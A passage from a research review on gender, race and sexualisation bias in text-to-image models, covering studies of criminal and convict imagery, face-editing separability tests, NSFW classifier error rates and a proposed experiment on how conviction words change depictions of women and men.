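When pictured alone, both managers and assistants were usually women. The score of 4.62 looked nearly neutral only because these two results cancelled out. When they were pictured together, the manager was usually a man, and the assistant was a woman somewhat less often than when pictured alone. A study that shows one person at a time could miss this effect of rank.

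The results for people alone conflict with *The Digital Mirror*, where DALL·E 3 showed 39 women among 311 workers. The two studies used different wordings and jobs, and *The Digital Mirror* generated its pictures through ChatGPT. Automatic prompt rewriting might explain some of the disagreement, but neither study tested this.

Wan and Chang measured only which gender appeared in each role. Their design could also show how women and men are depicted in the same role if the prompts fixed the genders, for example with "a female CEO and a male assistant" and the reverse. Researchers could then measure who stands taller and whose head is lowered, which would test Goffman's ideas about rank better than portraits of one person do.

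### Characters in stories

Stories can reveal more of what a model associates with a word. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt describes two people without saying which of them has a certain trait or causes a certain problem. The team requested each scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The models included GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, both much newer than those in the clothing tests.

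The four commercial models gave the trait or problem to the person the stereotype suggests in an average of 25.9% of photos. The rate was 9.6 points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics. These figures measure who gets which role in the story, and gender was only one of seven kinds of bias in the prompts.

Park and colleagues also reported that, across all three formats, a "creative person" repeatedly had colourful or casual clothes, a hippie-like style and an expressive posture, often with a laptop or a light bulb nearby. Current models evidently still add unrequested clothing and posture in response to a single word. The researchers did not compare creative women with creative men, and they do not report how often each detail appeared.

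Some of the differences were in the apparent reasons for people's behavior. Truck drivers who failed to help someone were shown as confused or incompetent, while optometrists who failed to help were shown as too busy. This looks like an effect of occupational status that counting suits and ties would not detect.

In another scenario, a blind person depended on others for practical help with everyday tasks, while a female nurse was emotionally vulnerable or depended on a man. The nurse differs from the blind person in more than gender, so the example can't show which word caused the vulnerability. Running the same story with a male nurse, and with a woman and a man who have no stated job, would show whether it came from "female", from "nurse" or from the combination.

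## Prompt experiments with words for crime and conviction

Researchers have studied crime words much less than job titles. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds a crime word to both "a woman" and "a man" and compares the pictures, so the interaction effect D is still unknown for crime words. In most existing tests, researchers prompt for "a criminal" or "an inmate" without naming a gender and record who appears.

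### Who appears as a criminal

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), an early test, used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 images each for 14 jobs and for the words "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". Reporters labelled perceived gender by hand and calculated skin colour from the pixels of each face. More than 80% of the inmate images showed people with darker skin, although people of colour made up less than half of the US prison population in the federal figures Bloomberg cited. The reporters' impression was that the terrorist images consistently showed men with dark facial hair, often with head coverings, but they did not measure facial hair or religious accessories.

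Later tests used larger samples or other models. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 10,000 pictures for "criminal" and another 10,000 for "terrorist". Their classifier labelled most of the people in the "criminal" pictures as Black and none of those in the "terrorist" pictures as White. In *Unveiling Bias*, by contrast, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for 100 pictures of a criminal, and 68% of the people looked White and 5% Black. They wonder whether the developers built the model to avoid the racial stereotype. Still, 94% of the people were men. The exact percentages call for some caution, because a single researcher labelled all the pictures and the published figures for "maid" and "mechanic" are identical, which looks like an error.

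In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) report the most detailed figures on conviction words. They generated more than 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL for each of 40 prompts and classified gender with CLIP. The table compares their four conviction words with three jobs.

| Prompt | Men | Women per 1,000 pictures | Average skin tone (1 to 10, higher is darker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a convict" | 97% | 25 | 8.7 |
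| "a felon" | 98% | 24 | 7.8 |
| "an inmate" | 96% | 40 | 8.0 |
| "a prisoner" | 95% | 52 | 8.0 |
| "a banker" | 97% | 33 | 5.8 |
| "a janitor" | 97% | 28 | 6.3 |
| "a lawyer" | 90% | 98 | 5.7 |

The model depicted bankers and janitors as men about as often as it did felons, so its shortage of women isn't specific to crime. AlDahoul's team found that 65% of the people were men when they asked the same model for "a photo of a person", and many different words raise the share above 90%. The conviction words did produce darker skin than the three jobs. But "a homeless person" and "a deportee" produced skin just as dark, so the model may associate darker skin with low status in general.

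These prompts produce so few women that they are an inefficient way to study how models depict female offenders. Collecting 100 women from "a felon" would take about 4,200 pictures. Those women might also look different from women generated from "a female felon", since naming the gender seems to have made clothes more gendered in the tests of job titles.

Rewriting prompts to diversify the people in the pictures can also add clothing and surroundings that the original prompt didn't specify. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) describes four Stable Diffusion XL pictures of "a thug", all showing a Black face as in a police file. ChatGPT's rewritten prompts instead called for a woman in a gang-like outfit, a biker, a masked graffiti sprayer and a hooded man in a dark alley.

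### What an averaged face leaves out

Ding's team wanted to make bias visible to people who don't read statistics, so they blended the pictures for each prompt into a single portrait. A program located the eyes and nose in each picture and rejected faces that turned too far to the side or tilted by more than about 18 degrees. It rotated each remaining picture to level the eyes and scaled it to place them 120 pixels apart on an 800 by 800 canvas. For every point on the canvas, the program took the median colour values across these pictures.

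This procedure removes head tilt and camera distance, two ways in which ordinary portraits of women and men differ. It also removes most of the body. The canvas ends 500 pixels below the eyes, or about 26 centimetres on a person whose eyes are 63 millimetres apart, so it can show a collar and part of the shoulders but not hands or posture.

The median also tends to hide features that appear in only a minority of the pictures. If 40% of the felons wore orange and the rest wore various other colours, the portrait might contain no orange. Women made up 2% to 5% of the pictures for the four conviction words, so their appearance has almost no influence on those portraits. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the portraits can erase biases in setting, objects and body position.

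Even the facial expressions are hard to interpret. An emotion classifier scored the prisoner portrait 91% "angry", the felon 80%, the inmate 57% and the convict only 14%, although the four words mean nearly the same thing. Each score comes from one blended face. Across all 40 portraits, darker skin correlated with higher anger scores, but the classifier may give dark faces higher anger scores regardless of their expression.

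### Editing a face to add a criminal record

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave models existing faces to edit. Physiognomy is the discredited practice of reading character from facial features. The researchers assembled 1,002 AI-generated faces, about half apparently female, and used them to test OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and Qwen, a model that anyone can download.

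Each request named one of four racial or ethnic identities and said whether the person should have a criminal record, for example "Make the person in the photo look Black and with a criminal record." OpenAI's model kept adding mugshot backgrounds and police placards, so the researchers changed the prompt to forbid text, numbers, signs, placards and anything in the style of a mugshot or identity card. In a separate prompt, they asked for a thriller character who would turn out at the end to be innocent or to have a criminal record. The published wording of this prompt does not forbid mugshots.

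Datta's team used a separability test to find out whether the two sets of pictures differed. They trained an image classifier on part of each set, then used it to sort new pictures, half from each set. If the sets looked alike, the classifier would be right about 50% of the time. As a check, they also split each set in two and trained a classifier to tell its halves apart. Because both halves came from the same kind of request, accuracy well above 50% would point to a fault in the procedure.

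| Correct answers (95% range) | OpenAI | Google | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 97% (94–100) | 83% (79–87) | 54% (42–67) |
| Mugshots and placards forbidden | 86% (76–95) | 77% (65–89) | Not reported |
| Thriller character | 87% (75–99) | 71% (59–82) | 61% (53–69) |

In the checks, accuracy averaged between 43% and 54%. Both commercial models therefore produced recognisably different pictures of people with and without a criminal record, while Qwen's pictures were hard or impossible to tell apart. The link between a criminal record and a particular look evidently varies by model.

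Forbidding police props lowered the classifier's accuracy on OpenAI's pictures from 97% to 86%, where chance is 50%. If the model obeyed the ban, props can account for only part of the difference in its pictures. Datta and colleagues do not report how often forbidden props still appeared. For Google's model, the ranges with and without the ban overlap so much that the ban may have had no effect.

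The ranges are wide because each figure averages only three runs. With three runs, the usual formula for a 95% range extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side. One of the checks on OpenAI's pictures had an average of 49% and a margin of 40 points, so it could hardly have revealed a fault. The range for the Google thriller pictures, 59% to 82%, barely overlaps the range for two halves of the innocent set, 37% to 60%. The margins cover only variation between runs with the same wording.

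### Why the test can't identify the features

A separability score measures how well a classifier can tell two sets apart, and very different changes can produce the same score. Suppose 72% of the people with a record had a scar and nobody without a record did. A classifier that used only scars would be right 86% of the time. A classifier that used only brightness would be equally accurate if the image generator made the pictures of people with a record darker, with the average brightness of the two sets about 2.1 standard deviations apart. The scars would be a stereotype about faces, but the darker pictures might be little more than a convention of crime photography.

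In a parallel experiment, Datta's team asked the models to make people look "gay" or "straight" and investigated which features distinguished the pictures. The classifier still reached 85% when they cropped the pictures to the face, so backgrounds could not explain the result. They estimated that hair contributed about 49% to a classifier's decisions for female-presenting faces and 22% to 27% for male-presenting ones. Some of that gap may arise because women's hair fills more of the picture, but it suggests that a model could depict the same trait differently in women and men. The researchers did not report these analyses for criminal records or break down the crime results by gender.

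They plan to share their pictures with vetted researchers, who could group the pictures by the apparent gender of the original face. A useful first step would be to train the classifier on pictures of men with and without a criminal record, then test it on pictures of women. If it were equally accurate on women, the visual signs of a record would probably be similar for both genders, whereas a drop in accuracy might mean the signs differ.

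The wording of the prompts would complicate such an analysis. A model might respond to "without a criminal record" by making people look unusually respectable, so that phrase is not a neutral baseline. Including the word "look" also amounts to asking the model to make the record visible. Someone who types "a woman convicted of theft" has not asked for that, so the experiment is weaker evidence about details that models add without being asked.

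### How refusals distort the sample

With the first prompt, OpenAI's model refused 79.3% of the requests for a Black person with a criminal record and 17.3% of those for a Black person without one. It also refused more often when people of other identities had a criminal record, but the gap was smaller. With the later prompts, both commercial models carried out more than 97% of the requests. The refusals therefore mainly affect the 97% accuracy figure.

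Uneven refusals change who is left in each set. Suppose the researchers sent equal numbers of requests for all four identities, and the model refused 40% of requests for non-Black people with a record and 15% of those for non-Black people without one. These two percentages are invented. Black people would then make up about 10% of the pictures with a record and 24% of those without. A classifier that used only race could sort 57% of a balanced test set correctly, even if the model drew each person the same way with and without a record.

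The model may also refuse the requests that would have produced the most stereotyped pictures, which would make the remaining pictures unusually mild. It refused 79.3% of the requests for pictures of Black people with a record. If, for example, 30% of the pictures it did produce showed handcuffs, the share without refusals could be anywhere between 6% and 86%.

These missing pictures matter a great deal for a study of what the model associates with convicted women, but less for a study of what users see, since users don't see them either. If the model refused to draw "a convicted woman" more often than "a convicted man", D would reflect both a difference in depiction and a difference in which requests succeeded.

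In the experiment on sexual orientation, OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then carried out the identical request on another attempt. Repeating refused requests doesn't solve the problem, because two teams could end up with different samples if one of them tried more often.

### How people have pictured women offenders

Image models learn from pictures that people made, so studies of court drawings and press photographs can suggest what to look for in generated images. *Sketching women in court* (Barlow, 2016) compares drawings of three women on trial in England with drawings of their male co-defendants. English law has banned sketching in the courtroom since 1925, so court artists work from memory, and their own expectations can influence what they draw.

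One of the women was the economist Vicky Pryce, who had accepted speeding points on behalf of her then husband, the politician Chris Huhne. In one drawing, Huhne stands level with the judge and speaks, while Pryce sits lower and listens. Another shows her alone in a glass dock in front of a packed courtroom. Barlow attended the trial and recalls that Huhne and a police officer were in the dock with Pryce and that the room was not full.

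Barlow also describes several of the women's faces as blank, which she connects with a lack of remorse. One of the male defendants also shows little emotion in the drawings of him, but she interprets his expression as self-control. The contrast may come more from her interpretation than from the drawings.

*(The Good), The Bad and The Ugly* (Barlow and Lynes, 2015) examines six press pictures of a woman convicted of sexual offences against children. A tightly cropped version of her mugshot cuts out most of her hair, and the lighting darkens her eyes. Barlow and Lynes consider the effect masculine and sinister. They interpret photographs of her smiling at work or with friends as evidence that she could deceive people. It is hard to imagine a picture that would count against their account if masculine pictures suggest deviance and feminine ones suggest deception.

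These studies are too small and too dependent on interpretation to show how women offenders usually appear, but they suggest hypotheses. Compared with convicted men, convicted women in generated pictures might more often sit below other people or stand alone in front of onlookers. Crime words in a prompt might also lead generators to show women closer up and without smiles.

The last two changes could occur even if a model had no special image of female offenders. In the portraits that Weinmann and colleagues generated, faces filled 10% of the picture for women and 13% for men. If the word "convicted" made a model use the same mugshot crop for everyone, with faces filling 20% of the picture, the figure would rise by 10 points for women and 7 for men. D would then be 3 points, even though convicted women and men were shown equally close up. The same could happen with smiles, because women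 smile more to begin with. The crime word would then have erased an existing gender difference rather than created a new one.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would combine "a woman" and "a man" with several crimes and with control phrases. For example:

| Added words | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline for each gender |
| "convicted of theft", "fraud", "assault" or "drug dealing" | Effect of a conviction for each crime |
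| "acquitted of theft" | Effect of courtroom language without guilt |
| "who witnessed a theft" | Effect of a crime word when the person is not the offender |
| "born in March" | Effect of adding any invisible fact |

The prompts should name different kinds of crime because a model might place a fraudster in an office and a thief in an alley. The acquittal is an important control because language-guided image systems can ignore words that reverse the meaning of a phrase. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), a system that finds people in pictures still selected a woman more than 80% of the time when told to "ignore the woman". If acquitted and convicted women look the same, the model is probably reacting to the crime words rather than the verdict.

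The number of pictures depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size D at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / D²

pictures, where p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares with the feature. The sum in brackets is largest, at 1, when every share is 50%. An interaction of 10 points then requires 784 pictures per cell, and one of 5 points requires 3,136. With 800 pictures in each of the 16 cells, the experiment would need 12,800 per model. That is practical, since AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 for a single word. The 800 could consist of 200 for each of four phrasings, such as "a woman convicted of theft" and "a female thief".

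Half of each batch could leave the composition open, to capture changes in setting and camera distance, and the other half could fix it. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) compared 93 stigmatised identities using prompts for front-facing photographs with a neutral background and daylight. Fixing the composition this way makes skin, clothing and expression easier to compare, but it suppresses the differences in framing that the open prompts would reveal. Each half would have only 400 pictures per cell, enough to detect an interaction of about 14 points in the worst case.

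Software can measure face size and head tilt. For clothing, posture and setting, three coders could answer concrete questions about each picture, such as whether the wrists are bound, whether the neckline is below the collarbone and whether anyone else stands higher. At 30 seconds per picture, this would take 320 hours in total. Earlier findings suggest also recording body weight and tattoos. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that up to half of the people generated for "terrorist" and "communist" were overweight, and none for "democrat". The person-finding system picked out tattooed people more often for "the drug dealer" and "the thief" than for a neutral description.

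Coders should not see the prompts and should view the pictures in random order. Complete blinding is impossible because a prison uniform reveals the condition and the person's gender is usually obvious. But researchers can hide the face and background while coders assess the clothes, and hide the clothes while coders assess the expression. Asking coders to guess the prompts at the end would show how well the blinding worked.

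Nobody would have to judge who looks like a criminal, a task Datta's team deliberately avoided giving to people. To also learn how dominant or threatening the figures seem, the researchers could ask a separate group. *AI-generated human stimuli for experimental social science* describes a comparable exercise, with 2,565 evaluations of 72 generated police officers who varied in race, gender and body composition.

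The researchers should choose one main feature and one main crime before generating any images. Ten features and four crimes give 40 possible interactions, and about two would appear significant by chance even if none existed. The researchers should make the same number of attempts for every request, record each refusal and save any rewritten prompts.

Finally, the experiments would have to account for race, which none of the proposed prompts mentions. In Stable Diffusion XL, prompts with conviction words produce pictures of people with much darker skin than prompts with most job titles do. If "convicted of theft" changed the apparent race of women more than that of men, a difference in clothing could come from the model's associations with race as well as with gender and crime. A second set of prompts that names both race and gender would help separate these associations, but each additional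 racial category would add 12,800 pictures.

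## Prompt experiments on sexualisation

Sexualisation here means depiction that stresses sexual appeal through exposure, pose or framing. The tests of crime words described above did not measure it, so the nearest evidence comes from other added words, mainly descriptions of appearance and names of countries. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the four-cell comparison. The experiment combined three genders with flattering, neutral and unflattering descriptions, and people rated the pictures.

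### Flattering and unflattering words

Dinkar and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for adjectives describing skin, hair, body type and other features, sorted into positive, neutral and negative. For hair, the lists include "silky", "curly" and "frizzy". Combining such words with "man", "woman" or "non-binary person" gave 1,496 prompts. The researchers ran each prompt through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model trained only on images marked safe for work. They also had language models expand each prompt into a longer description and ran that through both image models, for a total of 5,984 pictures. Every request began with "A full length realistic photo of", so most of the body should be in view.

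The researchers selected 300 prompts, with four pictures for each, to be rated. They recruited 60 raters living in the UK, all women or non-binary people aged 18 to 35 who used visual social media. Three raters scored each picture for nudity or sexualisation, from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Their agreement was 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, well below the 0.81 that Zhang and colleagues' annotators reached for items of clothing. The raters saw the prompt above the picture, so a word like "alluring" could have influenced their scores directly.

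About 78% of the ratings fell in the lower half of the scale and 22% in the upper half. The researchers tested for differences with an analysis of variance. Its F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation expected from the scatter within them, and is about 1 when a factor has no effect. Polarity, their term for whether a description was flattering, had the largest F (11.112). Gender had a smaller one (4.311), and the two factors interacted (6.506).

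Dinkar and colleagues conclude that negative descriptions raised the ratings regardless of gender, and that neutral prompts for women gave the least sexualised pictures. They don't publish the nine group averages, only a table of the differences between them. On their reading, the ratings compare with those for neutral prompts for women as follows, in points on the six-point scale.

| | Negative words | Neutral words | Positive words |
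|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.47 | 0 | +0.19 |
| Men | +0.49 | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Non-binary people | +0.42 | +0.43 | +0.25 |

Negative words raised the ratings by 0.47 points for women and 0.44 for men, so the interaction effect D for negative words is 0.03, which is close to zero. "Regardless of gender" fits non-binary people less well, because their ratings were just as high with neutral words as with negative ones. Positive words raised men's ratings by 0.57 points and women's by 0.19, and the women's rise was not statistically significant. The interaction in this experiment therefore comes from positive words and the non-binary prompts, not from negative words sexualising women in particular. Perhaps "athletic" and "toned" produced bare-chested men, but the researchers did not report results by word.

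The direction of all these effects depends on the signs in the published table. Dinkar and colleagues read each entry as the first group minus the second, but the function they used, from the statistics toolkit statsmodels, appears to subtract in the opposite order. If they copied its output unchanged, every plus in the table above should be a minus, and neutral prompts for women gave the *most* sexualised pictures.

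Their other results don't settle whether their reading should be reversed. On their reading, raters found women from flattering prompts more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women from neutral prompts. The opposite would make more sense, but reversing the reading would also make men from neutral prompts uglier than men from unflattering ones. The comparison between women and men is safer, since D for negative words stays close to zero either way.

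The effects are also small. The F statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.65 points within each group, so a difference of 0.47 points is a little over a quarter of that (d = 0.28). The pooled gender gap in head tilt in Weinmann and colleagues' portraits was somewhat larger (d = 0.35).

The published significance levels seem to treat all 3,600 ratings as separate observations, although three ratings of the same picture tend to agree. If the correlation between two raters is about 0.57, three ratings carry as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and the F values should be divided by about 2.1. Polarity (F = 5.2) and the interaction (F = 3.0) would still be significant, but gender (F = 2.0) would not. Even this correction is too lenient, because the pictures come from only 300 prompts, or about 33 for each combination of gender and polarity.

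If unflattering words did raise the ratings, it may be because some of them led the models to show more bare skin. The negative words for body type include "flabby" and "bony", traits that are easiest to see without clothes in a full-length photograph. The rating question covered nudity as well as sexualisation, so a high score need not mean that the models associate ugliness with sex. Comparing words about bodies with words about hair or teeth would help to show which explanation is right.

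Raters scored F-Lite's pictures about the same for sexualisation as Stable Diffusion's, with no significant difference, even though F-Lite was trained on safe-for-work images. Having a language model expand the prompt made no significant difference either. This is some evidence that prompt rewriting is not a major source of sexualisation, although commercial products use other rewriters with their own instructions.

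The raters also guessed each person's social class. The researchers interpreted the results as showing that women from neutral prompts looked the least sexualised and the highest in status, and cautiously suggest that some prompts trigger a "respectable" way of depicting women. But agreement on class was only 0.234, and the prompts did not name a social rank, so the study did not test how words like "wealthy" affect sexualisation.

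### A country as the added word

An older experiment found a much larger difference between groups of women. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1, now several generations old, to make 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. A typical prompt was "a front-facing photo of a woman from Venezuela", and others substituted "man" or a different country. The researchers had not planned to study sexualisation, but noticed it when the model's safety filter replaced some pictures of women with black squares.

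They then ran the pictures through an automatic detector that scores each picture for five categories: pornographic, "sexy", pornographic drawing, other artwork and neutral.

| Country named in prompts for a woman | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
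| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The order of the countries is more reliable than the exact scores. Ghosh and Caliskan describe the scores as probabilities, but Colombia's two scores add up to 1.24, and probabilities for categories that don't overlap can't total more than 1. The total may be above 1 because the two columns cover different sets of pictures. The British score is 0.16 in their table but 0.11 in their text.

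The prompts for men had an average "sexy" score of 0.04, compared with 0.26 for women, and none of them scored higher for "sexy" than for "neutral". Ghosh and Caliskan don't list the men's scores by country. If men from Venezuela and the UK both scored about 0.04, replacing "the UK" with "Venezuela" would add 0.61 to the women's score and nothing to the men's, which would be a very large interaction between gender and country.

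Some of the change was in framing. Pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women showed and accentuated the breasts and hips. Camera distance and sexualisation are hard to separate in these pictures, because a headshot shows little of the body or clothing to score.

The safety filter probably made the differences look smaller. It blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, presumably some of the most explicit. In an informal check with Safe Latent Diffusion, a version designed to suppress sexual content, prompts that had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5. Ghosh and Caliskan suspect that the pattern comes at least partly from the training images.

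### How detectors work and where they err

Detectors of this kind usually go by the name "NSFW classifiers", after the internet label "not safe for work". Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three designs:

- An image network learns directly from labelled pictures and gives a score for each category. The detector in the nationality experiment is of this type.
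- A small network takes the numbers that CLIP produces for a picture and turns them into one score between 0 and 1. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation describes a detector with this design for filtering image collections.
- A third design compares the picture's CLIP numbers with those of 17 undisclosed concepts and flags the picture if it is too close to any of them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses this method to black out pictures.

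Leu and colleagues counted false alarms using photographs of people that they considered free of sexual content. In a collection of more than 11,000 photographs from the web, all three detectors wrongly flagged women more often than men.

| Detector | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 1.25% | 0.21% |
| Small network on CLIP numbers | 18.53% | 0.66% |
| Distance from 17 concepts | 5.55% | 4.11% |

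In a second collection, the CLIP network flagged 5.12% of the women and 0.80% of the men, while the third detector flagged both at nearly the same rate. The size of the bias depends on both the detector and the photographs. The researchers did not match the women and men for clothing, so some of the gap may reflect more revealing outfits in the women's pictures. Leu and colleagues inspected the flagged pictures of women and found that most showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating or posing for a camera.

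Leu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture affected the result. Women's faces often had the most effect. In one picture, the CLIP network responded mainly to a woman's face, although a man with far more bare skin stood beside her. Among the few men that the detectors flagged, a significant portion had features associated with femininity. They conclude that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's bare torsos. They based this on individual maps, though, and a better test would change only the face.

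Such a bias can arise from training pictures even when every label is accurate. A detector learns which features go with the label "sexual", and if most pictures with that label show women, looking like a woman becomes one of those features. If clothing and gender are otherwise unrelated within each label, the detector should adjust the odds like this:

odds(sexual, given the clothes and a woman) = odds(sexual, given the clothes) × P(woman | sexual) / P(woman | safe)

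As an invented example, suppose women appear in 90% of the training pictures labelled sexual and 40% of those labelled safe. An outfit that would suggest a 30% chance of sexual content on its own would then score 49% on a woman and 7% on a man. Biased labels could have the same effect without any imbalance in numbers. If the labellers called a vest sexual on women but not on men, the detector would learn to do so too.

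Detectors also miss sexual content. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* that a detector from the same software library as the one in the nationality experiment flagged fewer generated pictures than either of two human raters did. Ghosh and Caliskan cite this to defend their results, since a detector that misses sexualised pictures would understate the problem. But such a detector can still make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

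Known differences in error rates by skin tone do not explain the main pattern in the nationality scores. Leu and colleagues tested an image network that wrongly flagged 0.73% of lighter-skinned people and 0.10% of darker-skinned people. If the "sexy" score has a similar skew, it would tend to lower Indian women's scores compared with British women's, yet Indian women scored higher. The skew could, however, partly explain Ethiopian women's low score.

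Some newer detectors build on models that can answer questions about a picture. *UnsafeBench* (2024) includes three of these alongside five conventional ones. The newer detectors also make errors. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of a set of nude and sexual test pictures.

In the four-cell comparison, a detector's false alarms mostly cancel out of D if it wrongly flags about the same share of women with and without the added word. Misses still distort D if the detector overlooks a larger share of sexualised pictures for one sex than for the other. Suppose it catches 60% of sexualised pictures of women and 30% of those of men, and an added word makes 20 more pictures in every 100 sexualised for both. The detector would record rises of 12 and 6 points, so D would appear to be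 6 points when it is really zero. Researchers could estimate and correct such errors by having people rate a random sample of pictures from each of the four cells.

### Executives, doctors and nurses

The tests of ordinary work clothing could not detect sexualisation, but Wolfe and colleagues came closer to the question with real photographs. They collected 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, leaving out suggestive ones, and measured how nine CLIP models associated them with two sets of phrases. One set was about sex or intimacy, such as "person to kiss", and the other named the profession. For each photograph w, they calculated

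s(w) = average similarity to the sex phrases − average similarity to the job phrases

and then compared women with men:

d = [average s(women) − average s(men)] / standard deviation of s across all the photographs

A positive d means the model placed the women closer to the sex phrases, relative to the job phrases, than it placed the men. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine models for business, in seven for medicine and in only three for science. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from one of the nine, ViT-L/14. In that model, d was 0.68 for business and 1.11 for medicine, but the result for science was null (d = −0.07).

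An ordinary stereotype about who runs companies could produce the result for business, even if the models don't associate women executives with sex. Because s subtracts one similarity from the other, d also rises if women are a poor match for "CEO" in a model, even when women and men are equally close to the sex phrases. Reporting the two similarities separately would show how much each contributes.

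Wolfe and colleagues also tested whether clothing affects how CLIP models recognise emotion. They used standardised photographs of ten white women, each pictured in a black shirt and in a bra while showing anger, sadness or happiness. For strongly expressed anger, seven of the nine models associated the emotion words significantly more with the fully clothed women. Five did so for sadness and two for happiness. ViT-L/14 showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for strongly expressed happiness (d = −1.08). The database had no photographs of men, so the experiment could not test whether clothing has the same effect for them.

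An image-captioning program built on one of the CLIP models used emotion words less than half as often for the partly clothed women. If an added word made generated women both angrier and less dressed, researchers measuring expression with such a tool might miss the anger.

Two studies of generated images of health-care workers are related but did not measure sexualisation. *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* examines biases of race, gender, age and ability in pictures from Midjourney 5 and ChatGPT-4. The nurse caring for a patient was always a woman, and she was shown holding the patient's hand instead of giving treatment, which is a stereotype but not a sexual one.

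*Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* covers 360 DALL-E pictures from 2022 and 2023, including some generated from female and male versions of the prompts "doctor" and "nurse". The researchers assessed sex, race and age. Others could rate the same pictures for sexualisation, but there are only four for each exact wording, so the margin of error on D could be as wide as 98 percentage points.

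Neither study includes police officers or executives. Testing whether models sexualise a female nurse or police officer more than her male colleague would take several hundred pictures for each of the four combinations of occupation and gender.

### What carries over to convictions

None of these experiments estimates the effect of "convicted", which resembles "flabby" only in being unflattering. If image models sexualise people because a description is unflattering, a conviction might affect women and men by similar amounts, which is how Dinkar and colleagues interpret their results for negative words. If the models undress people to display a bodily trait, the result for "flabby" doesn't apply to "convicted", because a conviction is not visible on the body.

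Even the similarity between women and men is uncertain. The effect of negative words differed between them by 0.03 points (D), with a margin of error of roughly 0.5 points after allowing for agreement between raters. The data are therefore consistent with an extra effect on women about as large as the overall effect of the negative words.

The nationality scores show that a phrase that doesn't mention clothes or sex can go with much more sexualised pictures of women. "Convicted of theft" mentions neither, but the same is true of "from Japan", which went with a low score. Conviction words might also have an indirect effect through race, since they produce darker skin in Stable Diffusion XL, but the low score for Ethiopian women suggests that darker skin alone need not make the pictures more sexualised. Models that users have fine-tuned could behave differently.

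A mugshot format could distort D for sexualisation, as it could for face size and smiles. In Ghosh and Caliskan's pictures, the average "sexy" score was 0.26 for women and 0.04 for men. If "convicted" led a model to show only heads, both scores might fall to about 0.02, which would make D −0.22. Asking for a full-length photograph in all four prompts, as Dinkar and colleagues did, would largely prevent this distortion.

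## Experiments inside the model

The experiments described so far compared finished pictures. When a model's files are public, researchers can also record the numbers that pass through it and look for the stage where "woman" and "man" begin to affect the output differently. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1.

The study used triplets of prompts that differ only in the gender word, such as "a person playing an instrument" and the same phrase with "a woman" or "a man". Most came from captions in four existing image collections, and ChatGPT wrote the rest.

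| Source of prompts | Triplets | Prompts | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC captions | 418 | 1,254 | 6,270 |
| COCO captions | 51,219 | 153,657 | 153,657 |
| TextCaps captions | 4,041 | 12,123 | 12,123 |
| Flickr30k captions | 16,507 | 49,521 | 49,521 |
| ChatGPT sentences about professions | 811 | 2,433 | 12,165 |

Some of the automatic word swaps produced errors, such as changing "a small group of people hikes" to "a small men of people hikes". The women's version has the same mistake, so it probably adds more noise than bias.

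### What matched noise controls for

A number called the seed determines the random noise a picture starts from. Wu and colleagues used the same seed for all three prompts in a triplet. The noise influences composition. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), a model's estimate of the finished picture at the first step already contains the overall layout, the main colours and the placement of objects. If the "woman" and "man" pictures started from different noise, a difference in camera distance between them could come from the noise alone.

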